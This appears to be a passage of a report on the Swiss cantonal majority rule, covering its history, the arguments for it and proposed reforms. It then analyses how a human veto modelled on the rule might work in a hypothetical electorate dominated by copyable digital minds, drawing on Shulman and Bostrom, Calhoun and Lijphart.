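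The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a proposal that nobody drafts leaves no record. Sager and Vatter's article gives no count of such cases. The best evidence comes from proposals that exist in two versions. In direct response to the cantonal defeat of 1975, the government removed from its economic policy article everything that might have affected the cantons' sovereignty. Parliament also dropped a federal power over advance payments of child maintenance from the family article before the vote, though this may simply reflect what its members thought right.

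The rule also affects which legal form Parliament chooses. Parliament can often reach a goal by an ordinary law, which needs only a popular majority. The law on individual taxation passed this way with 10 of 23 cantons in favour. The rule then moves the reform out of the constitution rather than stopping it. This is possible only where the federation already has the necessary power, so the family article of 2013 could not take this route.

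Parliament, including the chamber that is supposed to represent the cantons, has been a poor predictor of the cantonal majority. It had approved eight of the ten defeated proposals, often by large margins. The Council of States, where the small cantons have as much weight as in the cantonal count, passed the economic policy, culture and naturalisation articles with no more than five votes against each. Its members evidently did not know, or did not follow, what voters at home wanted.

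Campaigners seem to anticipate it better. On the evening of the 2020 vote, Christoph Mäder, president of the business federation Economiesuisse, told Swiss radio that the opponents had campaigned harder where they saw the best chance of success. He later told Schuler that they had campaigned nationwide and, like everyone, had set priorities, but he would not name the cantons they had focused on.

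The political scientist Marc Bühlmann and his team at the University of Bern counted newspaper advertisements until ten days before the vote. The opponents advertised more than usual in all cantons and considerably more in several of the small ones. Bühlmann thinks the concentration probably increased in the final days, which the count did not cover. He found no such pattern among the supporters, who needed the small cantons more.

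## Whether the rule protects minorities, and the proposals to change it

Defenders of the cantonal majority see its purpose as giving small cantons extra weight. They had to justify this after 12 June 1994, when the cantons stopped the culture and naturalisation articles. Four days later Andreas Gross, a Social Democrat from Zurich, submitted a parliamentary initiative, a request that parliament itself draft a change in the law. He wanted a new way of counting that would strengthen the equality of voters against the equality of cantons, but he left the method open. *Neubestimmung des Ständemehrs* (1995), the official reply by the National Council's Staatspolitische Kommission, recommended taking no action, by 7 votes to 5.

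The committee defends the rule on the grounds that the federation is a union of cantons as well as of citizens, that small and mountain regions need protection from the populous ones, and that constitutional changes should have broad support.

### A union of cantons

In 1848 a majority of the cantons accepted the constitution, which transferred some of their powers to the federation. Amendments often transfer more, so the committee considered it logical to require the agreement of a majority of the cantons each time. It saw the equal rights of cantons as no less important than the equal rights of citizens.

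The five members in the minority accepted federalism but thought that population growth had upset the balance. They cited the widening gap in voting weight between Appenzell Innerrhoden and Zurich. Gross warned that people who lose despite being in the majority would eventually reject federalism.

Oscar Fritschi, the committee's spokesman and himself from Zurich, thought that comparing two extreme cantons exaggerated the change. *Qualifiziertes Ständemehr bei Doppelmehrabstimmungen* (1993), the record of a debate on an earlier proposal, gives his figures for the blocking minority, which fell only from 11.2% in 1880 to 8.9% in 1980. The inequality remained, however, and the better answer came from Ruckstuhl, a member for St Gallen, who said that the Swiss had accepted a ratio of 11 to 1 when they founded the state. Stephanie Baumann of Bern, who spoke for the minority in 1995, recalled that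 her canton had opposed the rule even then.

Gross's warning has not come true so far. The cantons have overruled the voters twice since that debate. Both times the losing side campaigned for a new law or a new initiative, and the rule stayed in place. Voters also cannot take the equality objection to court, as the complaint about the 2020 result showed.

A more serious weakness of the premise is that it covers only amendments that take powers from the cantons. The committee itself wrote that "many" amendments do. Leni Robert of the Greens, who had proposed the reform debated in 1993, claimed that the blocked proposals had not mainly concerned the division of powers. A speaker for the FDP answered that the articles on education, economic policy and energy had deeply affected that division, and the texts of those articles support this. Rent control in 1955 is a weaker example, and the responsible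 business initiative of 2020 took no powers from the cantons, yet the rule still applied to it.

### Which minorities win

The committee also argued that a country as varied as Switzerland needs counterweights to the majority. Without them, it wrote, the densely populated cantons of the Midlands, the plateau between the Jura and the Alps, would outvote the poorer mountain and border regions and gradually alienate them from the federal state.

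The ten defeats do not fit this geography well. Aargau, a populous Midlands canton, was on the blocking side every time. Ticino, a mountainous canton on the Italian border, was on the losing side in nine of the ten. Uri, Schwyz and Glarus do fit, but they prevail only when larger cantons such as Aargau, St Gallen and Lucerne vote with them.

Robert argued that, among minorities, the rule systematically favours small, conservative, German-speaking cantons over Latin Switzerland (the French- and Italian-speaking regions) and the cities. The FDP speaker replied that the rule had often given French speakers more of a say than they would otherwise have had.

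The evidence was mixed in 1993, because French-speaking cantons had helped to block three measures in the 1970s. Robert's description has been far more accurate since then.

After the family article failed, Roger Nordmann, a Social Democrat from Vaud, argued that the Latin regions also had too few seats in the Council of States. He said French-speaking Switzerland had a quarter of the population but 17% of the seats, and Italian-speaking Switzerland had 5% of the population but 4% of the seats (Bühlmann, Hirter and Schaub 2024, *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*).

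The 17% matches the eight seats of Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Jura. It leaves out Fribourg and Valais, where most people also speak French. With those two and Italian-speaking Ticino, the Latin cantons have 7 of the 23 cantonal votes, or 30%. That is almost exactly their share of the population on Nordmann's own figures, so French and Italian speakers are not underrepresented. They lose because blocking a proposal takes 11.5 cantonal votes and they have too few allies.

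The French-speaking cantons also lose because a veto helps only people who want to keep things as they are, and in the recent defeats these cantons wanted the change. City dwellers are in the same position, and most cities have no cantonal vote of their own.

In 1848 the minority was easier to identify, because it was the cantons defeated in the Sonderbund war. In 1993 Jean-Michel Gros, a Liberal, reminded the National Council of a promise to those cantons that nobody would ever change the constitution without a majority of the cantons. He called the promise a moral commitment that had kept the peace. A Lega member from Ticino made the same point and said that small and outlying cantons, including his own, still feared the power of the federation.

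The religious conflict behind that promise is over, and the rule's defenders no longer cite it. Kurt Fluri of the FDP and Piero Marchesi of the SVP told the National Council in 2022 that Catholic and Protestant regions no longer need balancing, but that small cantons still need protection from large ones. This new justification is reasonable, but it lacks the force of a promise, and it does not help Fribourg, which lost the Sonderbund war and has also been on the losing side in the last four defeats.

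### Broad support

The committee argued that the cantons overrule only narrow popular majorities, so the minority they side with is nearly half of the voters and has a strong claim to stop a transfer of powers. This is probably the most persuasive part of the defence, because ordinary majorities are not supposed to rewrite a constitution at will.

The rule requires a wider spread of support across the cantons, not a larger popular majority. UN membership passed in 2002 with 54.6% of the vote, while the family article failed in 2013 with 54.3% because its supporters were less well distributed. A year later, the initiative against mass immigration passed with a smaller popular majority than the family article had won.

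One defence of requiring support across many cantons is that it stops one part of the country from imposing an amendment on the rest. But anyone who mainly wants broad agreement should prefer a higher popular majority, for instance 55%, for every amendment. That rule would have treated UN membership and the family article alike and given every vote equal weight.

### What other rules would have done

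Sager and Vatter (2013), in *Diverse Reformideen*, sort the proposed ways of counting into new majority rules, votes weighted by population and extra weight for particular minorities. The table applies them to the finance order of 1970, the family article of 2013 and the responsible business initiative of 2020. This assumes that everyone would have voted the same way, although parties would campaign differently under other rules. Cantonal votes are listed with yes first.

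| Rule | Finance order, 1970 | Family article, 2013 | Responsible business, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 9 to 13, rejected | 10 to 13, rejected | 8.5 to 14.5, rejected |
| One to three votes by population | 21 to 28, rejected | 25 to 25, rejected | 22 to 28, rejected |
| Votes in exact proportion to population | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Two-thirds of cantonal votes needed to overrule the people | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
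| Popular majority of 55% overrides the cantons | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| The larger of the two majorities wins | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Full votes for the six half-vote cantons | 10 to 15, rejected | 11 to 15, rejected | 9 to 17, rejected |
| Two votes for each Latin canton | 11 to 17, rejected | 17 to 13, accepted | 14.5 to 15.5, rejected |

Gross preferred a model, devised by students in Geneva, that would give each canton one to three votes. The ten cantons with less than 2% of the population would have one vote each, the eight with 2% to 4% would have two, and the eight with more than 4% would have three. That makes 50 votes, so an amendment would need 26. A voter in Appenzell Innerrhoden would still have about 25 times the weight of one in Zurich, partly because the smaller canton's half vote would become a full one.

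Under the early 1990s grouping used in the table, none of the three proposals would have passed. Lucerne, St Gallen and Aargau would each have three votes, and they usually side with the small cantons. In 2020 they would have cast nine of the 28 votes against the initiative.

The family article would have failed on a tie. But Valais, which voted yes, had grown to about 4% of the population by 2013, and with a third vote for Valais the article would have passed by 26 to 25. Sager and Vatter tested reform models on 40 years of votes and also found that small shifts in the weights have large effects.

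If each canton's vote were weighted exactly by population, all three proposals would have passed, because the cantons that voted yes had about 55% of the population in 1970, 56% in 2013 and 58% in 2020. But small cantons would then have no extra weight, so little of the original rule would remain.

Robert's proposal would have required two-thirds of the cantonal votes (15.5 of 23) to overrule a popular majority. She calculated that this would raise the theoretical blocking minority from 9% to 17.4%. Fritschi objected that the change would alter nothing essential, but also that it was far from a gentle adjustment.

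Past votes support his second objection. Nine of the ten blocked measures would have passed under her rule, all except the tenants' initiative of 1955, which 15 of the 22 cantonal votes opposed. Yet the rule would not have prevented the crisis that worried Robert most. The cantons rejected joining the European Economic Area by 16 to 7, enough to block it under her rule even if a narrow majority of voters had said yes.

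Sager and Vatter's own proposal would let the people override the cantons when a clear majority, for example 55%, votes yes. Of the ten proposals that the cantons have defeated despite a popular majority, only the finance order of 1970 reached that level, with 55.4%. The change would make little difference to most amendments, but it would matter for a proposal that divides the regions as sharply as the EEA did, and possibly for the new treaties with the EU.

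**The stronger majority.** The political scientist Wolf Linder suggests that when the two majorities conflict, the one with the larger percentage should win. In 2013 the popular yes was 54.3% and the cantonal no was 13 of 23 votes, or 56.5%, so the cantons would have won. In 2020 they would have won by much more, 63.0% to 50.7%. The voters would have won only twice, on the education article of 1973 (52.8% to 52.3%) and the economic policy article of 1975 (52.8% to 50%).

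Under Linder's rule, a proposal in effect passes if the popular yes share and the cantonal yes share add up to more than 100%. The constitution already uses such a sum for the tie-break question between an initiative and a counter-proposal. This provision dates from an amendment of 9 February 2003, according to Fedlex (2003), the government's platform for legal texts. Before then, neither text took effect if the voters preferred one and the cantons the other.

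Because Linder's rule favours neither side in advance, it could also let the cantons pass an amendment that most voters had rejected. The SVP's asylum initiative of 2002 won 54.3% of the cantonal votes, a larger share than the 50.1% of voters who rejected it. Under Linder's rule it would have become part of the constitution.

Giving the six half-vote cantons full votes would help Basel-Stadt and Basel-Landschaft, but the other four are small and usually vote no, so the defeated proposals would have lost by more.

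In 2013 the mayor of Bern and a former mayor of Zurich suggested giving extra weight to the large cities. If cities had had their own votes and all had voted yes, the finance order would have needed five of them to pass, the family article four and the responsible business initiative seven.

Giving a minority extra votes helps a measure only if the minority supports it. Doubling the votes of the Latin cantons would have passed the family article, but the 2020 initiative would still have failed by one cantonal vote because Valais voted against it. In 1970 the change would have widened the defeat, since four of the six Latin cantons at the time voted no.

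### Six attempts in parliament

Since 1975 the National Council has rejected six proposals to weaken the cantonal majority.

| Submitted | Proposed by | Content | Vote, for to against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Franz Jaeger | Approval by about eight cantons is enough | About 1 to 4 |
| 1993 | Leni Robert | Two-thirds of cantonal votes needed to overrule the people | 52 to 99 |
| 1994 | Andreas Gross | New way of counting, method left open | 54 to 90 |
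| 2002 | Fehr, Social Democrat | No cantonal majority needed if the Council of States approves by, for example, two-thirds | 69 to 97 |
| 2013 | Roger Nordmann | Adapt the cantonal majority and the Council of States to today's population | 58 to 113 |
| 2020 | Green group | Two-thirds of cantonal votes needed to overrule the people | 77 to 105 |

The least known proposal, from 2002, would have let the economic policy, culture, naturalisation and family articles pass with the popular majority alone, because the Council of States had approved all four by more than two-thirds. The responsible business initiative would still have failed, because the Council had recommended rejecting it.

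Most of these proposals followed a defeat. Jaeger submitted his the day after the economic policy article failed, and the Greens submitted theirs the day after the vote on responsible business. Robert was reacting to the EEA vote. The timing made it easy for opponents to dismiss the proposals as the work of bad losers, and Gros remarked in 1993 that emotion usually prompted such proposals. Support depended on party. According to Bühlmann and colleagues, the whole left supported Nordmann's proposal, but it won only three votes from other parties.

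Opponents of reform have relied most on the argument that the two majorities rarely conflict. Robert replied that conflicts were becoming more common. She cited 50 votes that needed the double majority between 1950 and 1970, and 120 between 1971 and 1990. The cantons overruled the voters twice in the first period and three times in the second, so the share of such votes that ended in conflict fell from 4% to 2.5%. Five cases are too few to prove much, but the lower share supports the SVP speaker Nebiker, who attributed the extra conflicts to the growing number of votes.

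Conflicts are rare, but that does not by itself justify the rule, since it also means that small cantons would lose little if the rule changed. Nebiker made a better argument for it. He said that if the two majorities never disagreed, Switzerland could abolish the double majority, because protection for a minority has to take effect now and then.

Opponents also call any new threshold arbitrary. Fritschi asked why it should be two-thirds and not three-fifths or three-quarters, and concluded that one must either keep the equality of people and cantons in full or give it up. But the existing rule already gives cantons unequal votes, since six have only half a vote. Nebiker, of Basel-Landschaft, admitted that his canton's half vote was not appropriate either, but treated that as a separate question.

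The objection that reform would have to extend beyond the cantonal majority is harder to answer. If Zurich deserves more weight than Uri in a constitutional vote, the same reasoning applies to the Council of States, where both have two seats. Gros thought that Zurich's members would then need three votes each and Uri's one. Some members of the 1993 committee were open to changing the balance between people and cantons, but only as part of a general review that included the Council of States, so they voted against Robert's proposal.

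The committee that examined Nordmann's proposal objected that a system tied to population would need constant adjustment, and that no canton had ever complained about the present one. The concern about adjustment is reasonable, since Valais could have decided the vote on the family article by moving from one size group to another. A rule with a fixed threshold, such as Robert's or the 55% rule, would avoid this problem.

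The Greens came closest to changing the rule in June 2022, when their proposal won 42% of the votes cast, up from 34% for the identical proposal in 1993. Balthasar Glättli stressed that they wanted to adjust the cantonal majority, not abolish it. That may have won over some members, but the proposal fell well short of a majority in the chamber where the large cantons have the most seats.

### Changing the rule under the rule

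Even with a majority in the National Council, a reform would have needed the agreement of the Council of States, where the small cantons are strongest. Any reform would also amend the constitution, so it would then need a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters. Sager and Vatter consider this the reason why none of the models has much chance. Ruckstuhl told the National Council the same in 1993 and thought it was not worth drafting a bill.

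The one-to-three-vote model would be hard to adopt. The eight largest cantons and the two Basels would gain weight compared with today, but together they have 9 of the 23 cantonal votes, three short of the majority needed to change the rule. Six middle-sized cantons and four small half-vote cantons would lose a little weight, and Uri, Schwyz, Glarus, Zug, Schaffhausen and Jura would lose more than half of theirs.

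Even the nine votes are doubtful. Lucerne, St Gallen and Aargau would gain weight in the count, but they are usually on the winning side already, and the reform would help the cantons they vote against. Ruckstuhl opposed the model even though, as he pointed out, it would give his own canton of St Gallen three votes and self-interest should have made him a supporter.

The two-thirds rule would leave the relative weight of the cantons unchanged, but half of the cantonal votes would no longer be enough to block a measure. The twelve German-speaking cantons that rejected each of the last four blocked measures have 10 cantonal votes. If they voted against the reform to keep their blocking power, its supporters would have to win 12 of the other 13 votes.

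Reformers could bypass parliament with a popular initiative, but it would still need a majority of the cantons. In 1995 a movement called Renaissance Schweiz-Europa, active mainly in French-speaking Switzerland, announced an initiative to give cantons one to three votes according to the size of their electorates. It never came to a vote. Reformers could also hope for a total revision of the constitution, in which an unpopular change might pass as part of a larger package, as the metric system did in 1874. But the total revision of 1999 kept the cantonal majority as it was.

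The cantons have accepted changes to the counting rules before, approving an additional cantonal vote for Jura in 1978 and the sum of percentages for tie-break questions in 2003. Neither change took a veto away from a group of cantons that expected to need it, whereas the reformers are asking the cantons that win under the present rule to give up that advantage. The Swiss last replaced the basic rule for joint decisions in 1848, after a civil war.

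## How a human veto on the Swiss model would work among digital voters

Zurich's population took about 150 years to grow fivefold. A population of digital minds could grow as much within months, because software is easy to copy.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains how the number of digital minds could grow quickly. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a program exactly, and manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the programs earn enough to pay for it. The first digital minds might be few and expensive, but their number could then grow exponentially until some other limit stopped it. If 1,000 digital minds doubled in number every month, there would be about 131 million after 17 months.

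Shulman and Bostrom write that ordinary democratic principles would give an enormous digital supermajority a right to political control, including control over transfer payments and property law. They also expect rapid turnover among digital minds, because whoever runs the hardware could delete an outdated mind and replace it with a copy of the newest edition. Much of a digital electorate could therefore be new at each vote.

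Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that someone might mass-produce minds that reliably support a particular cause. In that case, they argue, a society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. They offer all their propositions tentatively. In *Ideas wanted*, a researcher at the same Oxford institute asked readers of an online forum whether democracy could or should survive in a world of copied human minds.

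The 2020 paper describes one possible modification. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change to stop anyone from winning elections by paying for the most "voting-clones". For instance, the creator might have to share one vote with all the copies. If 90 million digital minds were copies of 10,000 originals, and the copies of each original shared one vote, they would have 10,000 votes in total, against 9 million for 9 million humans. The digital minds could not outvote the humans, but each would have only one nine-thousandth of a vote.

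A veto modifies the principle differently. Every digital mind keeps a full vote, but humans can stop certain decisions.

### A hypothetical case

No state has digital voters, and nobody knows whether digital minds will ever exist. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance that digital minds will be created by 2050. Assuming a first digital mind by 2040, the median expert thought that within five years all digital minds together could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. That figure measures how much well-being they could experience, not how many voters there would be. The sample probably overrepresented people who take the subject seriously. Even so, these experts expected public support for full civil rights for digital minds to remain limited in the first decade.

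Some legislators want to rule out rights for AI. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, twelve US states have considered bills since 2022 that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that they are not conscious or do something similar. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Legal personhood would not by itself give AI systems the vote, since corporations are legal persons and cannot vote.

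Recent proposals for AI rights mostly concern rights other than voting. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, but they consider political rights probably unnecessary. Brensing (2026) looks to company law for a form of legal personhood, with a pilot project that uses EU limited companies.

The claim to a vote is stronger for a mind that closely resembles a human one. The main example in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) is Emma, an imaginary company's emulation of a human brain. The company might need to appoint a welfare officer to defend her interests to avoid wrongfully disenfranchising her, but this would be far from enough, because nobody would represent her in the wider legal and political systems she also lived under.

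The three designs below are this report's own, as are the calculations and judgements about them. The later points about membership, scope and deadlock are also its own, except where a source is cited. The designs apply the Swiss counting rule to an invented electorate of 9 million human and 90 million digital voters. The examples assume that everyone votes and that the human voters live in the cantons in the same proportions as the people who voted in November 2020.

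### Digital voters in the existing cantons

The simplest design leaves the constitution as it is, and each digital voter registers in a canton.

If digital voters registered in proportion to the human population, every canton would have ten of them for each human. Even if all 9 million humans voted no, the amendment would win the national vote and all 26 cantons with the support of just over 55% of the digital voters in each canton, so the cantonal count would give the same result as the national one.

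The smallest possible blocking minority would still be 9.2% of all voters, or about 9.1 million. But only 1.65 million humans would live in the cantons where these votes have to come from, so at least 7.4 million of the blocking voters would be digital.

Digital voters might not spread out so evenly. Suppose they all stayed out of the fourteen cantons that can block an amendment with the fewest voters. Humans would then control those cantons' 11.5 votes, enough for a veto. But Appenzell Innerrhoden would have only about 17,500 human voters, and if 18,000 digital voters, one in 5,000, registered there, the digital side would have the 12 cantonal votes it needs. A human has to move house to vote in another canton, while a digital mind might only need to run on a different server.

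The existing rule could even help digital voters against humans while digital voters were still a minority, because it favours groups that are strong in enough cantons, and digital voters could choose which cantons to concentrate in. If there were only 1.65 million of them, all in those fourteen cantons, they would make up 15.5% of the electorate and could block any amendment that the humans wanted.

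### Two blocs with one vote each

In the second design, humans and digital minds form two blocs. Each bloc has one vote, which goes the way most of its members voted. An amendment needs both votes to pass because, as in the Swiss count, a tie defeats it.

Half of the human voters, or 4.5 million people, could then block any amendment, though they are only about 4.5% of all voters. That is roughly half the share that could in theory block an amendment in Switzerland. A veto by so few is also more likely here, because humans and digital minds might disagree much more sharply than Uri and Zurich do.

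The table shows how large a national majority each rule could overrule, depending on how far apart the two groups are. The Swiss column uses the earlier example in which the small cantons have 40% of the voters.

| Gap in support between the two groups | Swiss rule, small cantons can block up to | Two blocs, humans can block up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 56% yes | 59% yes |
| 20 points | 62% yes | 68% yes |
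| 30 points | 68% yes | 77% yes |
| 50 points | 80% yes | 95% yes |

The two-bloc figures are higher because humans are only one voter in eleven, so their no votes hardly lower the national total.

In the count of blocs, each human has ten times the weight of a digital voter. That is less than the present inequality of at least 38 to 1 between Appenzell Innerrhoden and Zurich, but the human advantage would grow with every new copy. With 900 million digital voters it would be 100 to 1, and the blocking minority would fall to 0.5% of all voters. The number of humans needed to block a proposal would stay at 4.5 million, so copying could not weaken the veto, though it would make it look increasingly extreme.

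Turnout would also matter. If 47% of humans voted, as the Swiss did in November 2020, and every digital mind did, 2.1 million people could block an amendment with 2.2% of the ballots.

The digital bloc also has a veto, which takes 45 million no votes. The separate national count becomes unnecessary, since any amendment that wins a majority in both blocs also wins a majority of all voters. This design protects humans as a group but not minorities among them. The small cantons would lose the extra weight they have today.

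### Twenty-three cantons and one digital vote

The third design is meant to keep that weight. Humans keep their 23 cantonal votes, digital minds get one vote of their own, and an amendment also needs a popular majority of all 99 million voters. An amendment would need 12.5 of the 24 votes, so 12 could block it.

Opponents need the fewest human votes to collect 12 cantonal votes if they win narrowly in the thirteen cantons with the fewest voters per cantonal vote, plus Solothurn. That takes about 865,000 human no votes, which is 9.6% of the humans and 0.9% of all voters. An amendment that 90% of humans and every digital voter supported could therefore fail. The blocking minority among humans is almost the same as in Switzerland today, but the electorate is eleven times larger.

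This design also takes protection away from humans. Today an amendment that most Swiss voters reject cannot pass, however the cantons vote. With 90 million digital voters in the national count, the human popular vote would hardly matter. If the digital voters approved an amendment, it would need only 11.5 human cantonal votes, so in theory it could pass with the support of just over 9% of human voters.

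Past Swiss votes give a more realistic picture. Four proposals won a majority of the cantons but narrowly lost the popular vote. With the digital voters' support, all four would have passed against a human majority. Of the ten proposals that the cantons blocked, that support would have saved only the 1975 economic policy article, by breaking the 11 to 11 tie among the cantons.

The digital minds would probably not be content either. Their one vote would count as much as Uri's, and Uri would have only about 42,000 voters in this example. Their real protection would be the popular majority, which no amendment could win if 55% of them voted no.

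Counting the human popular vote separately would restore the protection that humans lose. An amendment would then need a majority of all voters, a majority of human voters and 12.5 of the 24 cantonal votes, so the small cantons could still block it.

| Design | Fewest humans who can block alone | Share of all voters | Human opposition that can still lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital voters spread evenly over the cantons | Not possible | None | 100% |
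| Two blocs | 4.5 million | 4.5% | Just under 50% |
| Twenty-three cantons and one digital vote | 865,000 | 0.9% | Almost 91% |

Only the two-bloc design gives a veto to a human majority and to nobody smaller. The remaining questions therefore mainly concern that design.

### Who belongs to the human bloc

A Swiss voter who pretended to live in another canton would gain little, but a digital mind that passed as human would multiply its voting weight by ten. The human bloc would need a register that keeps out digital minds posing as humans.

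Researchers have already worked on a similar problem, because bots and fake accounts threaten online votes among humans. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) requires that only natural persons take part and that each has one vote. It also requires that people who have lost every document, or even their memory, can regain their vote. According to the paper, most experts on voting security still recommend in-person paper ballots, partly because almost all electronic methods leave voters open to coercion. A human bloc might have to vote that way even if the digital bloc voted online.

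Emulations of human brains are harder to classify. Bostrom and Shulman think an emulation could be conscious and could count as the person's survival, much like waking from a coma. Someone who chose emulation to escape a fatal illness would then have a good claim to stay in the human bloc. But if every emulation had a full human vote, the copying problem would return. Nine million copies of one emulated person would make up half the bloc and could defeat every amendment on their own.

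If emulations moved to the digital bloc instead, people who survived as emulations would lose nine-tenths of their voting weight. The shared vote from the 2020 paper would avoid this by giving each person born one human vote, divided among all copies of that person. Copying would then never enlarge the human bloc. After some generations, however, most of its members might be emulations, who could have more in common with other digital minds than with people who need food and housing.

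Humans could also lose control of their bloc while remaining members of it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AI systems might find humans easy to persuade, and suggest limiting people's exposure to such systems or giving them "guardian" AIs as advisers. Under the two-bloc rule, supporters of an amendment would have to persuade just over half of 9 million people, so they would direct all their persuasion at that group.

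### Whether anyone can add a bloc

Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Different kinds of digital minds might reasonably ask for their own blocs, as the people of the Jura asked for their own canton.

If the digital bloc split in two, its two votes could defeat the single human vote. Humans would lose their veto although nobody had voted to abolish it. The third design would preserve the veto for longer, but 24 digital votes could outvote the 23 human ones.

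Swiss cantons face no such risk, because the constitution names each of them and adding one requires a double majority. A constitution with two blocs could name them too. A simpler safeguard would be to state that no amendment passes without a majority of the human voters, instead of relying on a tied vote between blocs. This rule would work with any number of other blocs.

If digital minds received the vote before the human veto existed, introducing the veto by amendment would need at least 40.5 million digital votes, or 45% of their electorate, even if every human voted in favour. If the veto was already in place when they received the vote, repealing it would need a human majority.

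### Which decisions need human consent

The Swiss double majority does not cover ordinary laws.

Small cantons can accept this because they rarely oppose the rest of the country as a bloc and have strong representation in the Council of States. Outnumbered humans would be in a worse position. In every canton, ten of every eleven voters would be digital, so digital voters could choose the members of both chambers and win any referendum on a law.

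Many decisions about money are made through ordinary laws. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. Suppose a fund can pay 9 million humans 33,000 francs a year each. If 90 million digital minds have an equal claim, it can pay everyone only 3,000 francs. That might be plenty for a mind that needs only electricity and hardware, but a human could not live on it. A veto over constitutional amendments alone would not stop a law that divided the fund this way.

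Extending the veto to all laws would let half of the humans block any budget or regulation, including rules that affect only digital minds. Limiting it to a list of protected subjects seems more workable. The list could include voting rights, membership of the blocs, a minimum income for humans and rules on the creation of new minds.

The Swiss constitution authorizes the country's two main federal taxes only for a limited time, so the cantonal veto applies whenever they come up for renewal. A similar limit on certain taxes or payments would let humans reconsider them regularly without voting on every law.

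Any list of subjects covered by the veto leaves borderline cases. In Switzerland, parliament decides them, as in the dispute over the EU treaties. With a digital majority in both chambers, the bloc that the veto restrains would decide when it applies. Humans would need a court or another body that both blocs had accepted, or the right to decide for themselves which proposals fall under the veto, though that right could turn into a veto over everything.

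Even a wide veto can only stop decisions. Shulman and Bostrom describe how competition from cheap digital labour could push wages below what humans need to survive. This would happen without a vote, so humans would have nothing to veto. To stop it, they would need new laws, and they would need digital votes to pass them.

### When both sides block

Under the two-bloc rule, neither side can pass an amendment without the other's consent. In Switzerland, equivalent deadlocks have usually ended in a compromise or a change of opinion, typically after about six years.

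A six-year delay might feel much longer to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans if they had enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, six years would last 6,000 subjective years. Emergency powers raise the same problem, since a Swiss emergency act without a constitutional basis can run for a year before it needs the double majority. In that year, a much faster population could change almost everything the humans wanted to protect.

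The formula that Wolf Linder suggests for Switzerland could break some deadlocks between human and digital voters. An amendment would pass if the percentage of humans in favour and the percentage of digital voters in favour added up to more than 100%. With 40% of humans and 70% of digital voters in favour, the sum would be 110%, and the amendment would pass even though most humans voted against it.

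The formula works well only when both blocs are divided. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI can produce a whole population with identical motives. If 99% of the digital minds voted yes, 99% of the humans would have to vote no to stop an amendment. Human voters have rarely been that united, so the formula would in effect abolish their veto.

Bostrom and Shulman also discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that would permanently enforce agreements, for example to protect a minority's rights. Both sides could build such a system together so that each could trust it, although the less capable side might miss a hidden weakness. Humans could instead design it themselves and let the digital side inspect it, if they could design one good enough. A treaty bot might keep the human veto in force, but Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI would help opponents reach an agreement in the first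 place.

The constitution would therefore have to say what happens while there is no agreement. In Switzerland, the old law simply continues after most defeats, which favours whichever side is happier with it. Federal tax powers instead lapse on a fixed date unless they are renewed, so either side can threaten to let them run out. Continuing the old law is safer for services that both humans and digital minds depend on, such as courts or the electricity supply. A time limit suits new powers that one side distrusts, because the side that wants to keep them has to win the other's consent again.

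## Arguments for and against a human veto

A human veto would let a few million people stop decisions that a much larger electorate wants, so it needs a strong justification. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. Humans would be a permanent minority.
2. Some human interests are vital, because people could not recover from losing them.
3. A share of the vote cannot protect those interests.
4. A veto costs the majority little.

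Anyone who accepts these premises, and thinks a society owes a permanent minority whatever protection it can provide without much sacrifice, should favour a human veto. But the premises support a veto only over decisions that threaten vital interests, not over those that humans merely dislike.

### Two theories of the minority veto

Political thinkers worked out most of this argument for human minorities. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and vice-president of the United States from 1825 to 1832, gave the best-known early version. His posthumous book *A Disquisition on Government* starts from the claim that people feel what affects them more strongly than what affects others, so whoever holds power will tend to use it for themselves. Elections move power from the rulers to the majority of voters, but he argued that the majority has the same tendency. Taxation gives it plenty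 of opportunity to act on that tendency, because some people always pay more than they get back, while others get back more.

Calhoun did not think a written constitution would protect the minority, because the minority would read its limits strictly, the majority would read them loosely, and only the majority could enforce its reading. He concluded that each major interest in society must be able to stop the government. He called the separate consent of every interest, each deciding by its own majority, the "concurrent majority", and contrasted it with the "numerical majority" of all voters counted together. The Swiss popular majority is a numerical majority, while the cantonal majority is a weak form of concurrent majority because it does not need the consent of every canton. A rule that gave humans and digital minds one collective vote each would be close to what Calhoun wanted.

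The minority Calhoun had in mind was the slaveholding South. According to Infoplease's *Calhoun, John Caldwell*, the Confederate constitution later embodied his theories. The *Disquisition* denies that all people are equally entitled to liberty, which it calls "a reward to be earned". Enslaved people had the most at stake, and they would have had no veto.

The modern theory of minority vetoes comes from the political scientist Arend Lijphart, who studied how deeply divided societies can remain democratic. In his model, as summarised in *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures* (Haymond, 2020), all the major groups govern together, run their own affairs as far as possible and hold public posts in proportion to their size, and each can veto decisions that touch its vital interests. Lijphart called the veto the "ultimate weapon" and considered it a success only if it protects those interests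 and groups seldom use it. He expected restraint because a group with a veto feels safe, fears the other side's veto and wants to avoid deadlock.

Lijphart's critics doubt that groups will use a veto sparingly. Donald Horowitz, whom Haymond cites, warned that strong guarantees can cause a deadlock in government that is very hard to end. Others expect groups that never accepted the arrangement to use the veto to wreck it. Butenschøn (1985), in *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, reviewed the criticism and concluded that the theoretical arguments against Lijphart's model carry considerable weight.

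### Outnumbered, or always outvoted?

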